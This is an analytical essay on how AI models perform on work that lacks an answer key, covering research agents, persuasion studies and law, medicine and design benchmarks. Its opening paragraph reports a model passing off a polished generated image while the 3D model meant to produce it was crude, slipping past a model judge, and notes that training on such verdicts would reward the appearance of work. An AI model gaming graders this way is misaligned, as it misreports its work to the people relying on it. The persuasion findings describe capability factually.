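The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while the 3D model that was supposed to produce the picture was crude and misshapen. A judge can miss this unless it opens the 3D file in the right program and looks around, which agents still do poorly. If developers trained GPT-5.5 on this judge's verdicts, it could learn to make better pictures without improving its 3D work.

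### Research questions without an answer key

In tests of AI research, an agent usually has to improve a number, such as the speed of a training run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Toner, (2026) tested whether agents could handle the parts of research that no program can score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the answers weren't online, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. One author from each original paper helped review the result as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

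The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The papers were still bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One then concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Reviewers also found the writing in both papers hard to follow. Money wasn't the obstacle, since neither agent used even half of its budget for model calls.

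The agents succeeded at work a computer can check but failed at deciding what evidence would settle a question, which is close to what the doubters predict. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in almost all the same ways.

But the sample is very small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. The study also doesn't show how well skilled people would have done in six days, and plenty of competent researchers would fail to write a NeurIPS-standard paper in that time. The result still counts against the AI-research route as of mid-2026, because the agents lacked the research taste that route needs. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads don't settle this, because they don't show how much of that work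 was open-ended.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. This is mildly encouraging, because developers could use models as graders if they can recognise bad research more reliably than they can avoid producing it. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The agents also received major and minor faults in a single list, and they mostly responded by adding caveats.

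### Persuasion

AI has already beaten human experts at persuasion in text conversations, a task with no answer key. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

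The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching from the same AI narrowed that gap only to 4.1 points. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

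Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. Tying with elite debaters still takes the ability of a skilled human, so the result contradicts the view that AI can't reach that level without an answer key.

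The persuasion result doesn't help much with the question of whether training on graded tasks transfers to other skills. The AI persuaders included ChatGPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, so training on graded mathematics can't be the whole explanation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that an earlier study by Hackenburg's group found that the number of facts in a reply mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring the reply to the listener. A model learns most of its facts by predicting text.

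Persuasion is also easier to grade than it looks, because a developer can measure the change in a person's rating within about 15 minutes, without knowing the correct argument in advance. The developer could train a model on that change, though this would be slower and more expensive than testing code. Good advice has no such quick measure, and a model that learned to persuade people wouldn't necessarily learn to be right.

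### Law and medicine

In law and medicine, the newest results depend more on model judges and customers' opinions. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical work, OpenAI reports 63.4% for Astra and 60.5% for Sol, as graded by another OpenAI model. The gain is small, and given the Remote Labor Index results, it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from it without doctors' own assessments.

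OpenAI's launch post also quotes Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, who thinks Astra approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". He may well be right, but this is a customer's endorsement in an advertisement rather than a test result.

Artificial Analysis runs a more careful test with Harvey, using 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. Three judges mark each document against a list of criteria, and a document that contains a material fabrication gets no credit, however many criteria it meets. In the café owner's case, this rule would fail a memo that made up a clause in her lease, but it wouldn't catch one that got the facts right and advised her to offer the landlord too much.

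### How fast each kind of work is improving

In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy argues that AI is improving faster, or at least more measurably, where a computer can check the answer than in fields like writing and consulting. He offers this as an explanation of what people see. It is plausible, but he gives no measurements.

OpenAI's figures for its two latest flagship models allow a rough check:

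| Kind of work | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Programming | DeepSWE | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Office software | AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Clinical work | HealthBench Professional | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Design | OpenAI's internal test | 47.4% | 50.0% |

Scores in clinical work and design, where grading is hardest, rose by less than 3 points, as Karpathy would expect, but programming scores rose even less on this test. The biggest gain was in office software, where a program can check many results and where OpenAI says it trained the model for professional settings. This pattern fits direct training better than general transfer from mathematics. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI tested them itself. The Next Web also reports that five figures in the launch post changed after publication.

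Progress in the harder fields has been fast over a longer period. On GDPval, GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a win rate of 12.4% against experts, and GPT-5, released in 2025, had a win rate of 38.8%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months. We can't conclude from these percentages that mathematics improved faster or slower, because that rise and a rise from 83.0% to 97.6% on a mathematics test have no common unit.

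Task length, as in METR's time horizon, is the natural candidate for a common unit for comparing AI performance across fields. It works fairly well for software, where longer tasks are usually harder for AI. But when the Center for AI Safety tried it on the Remote Labor Index, models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly.
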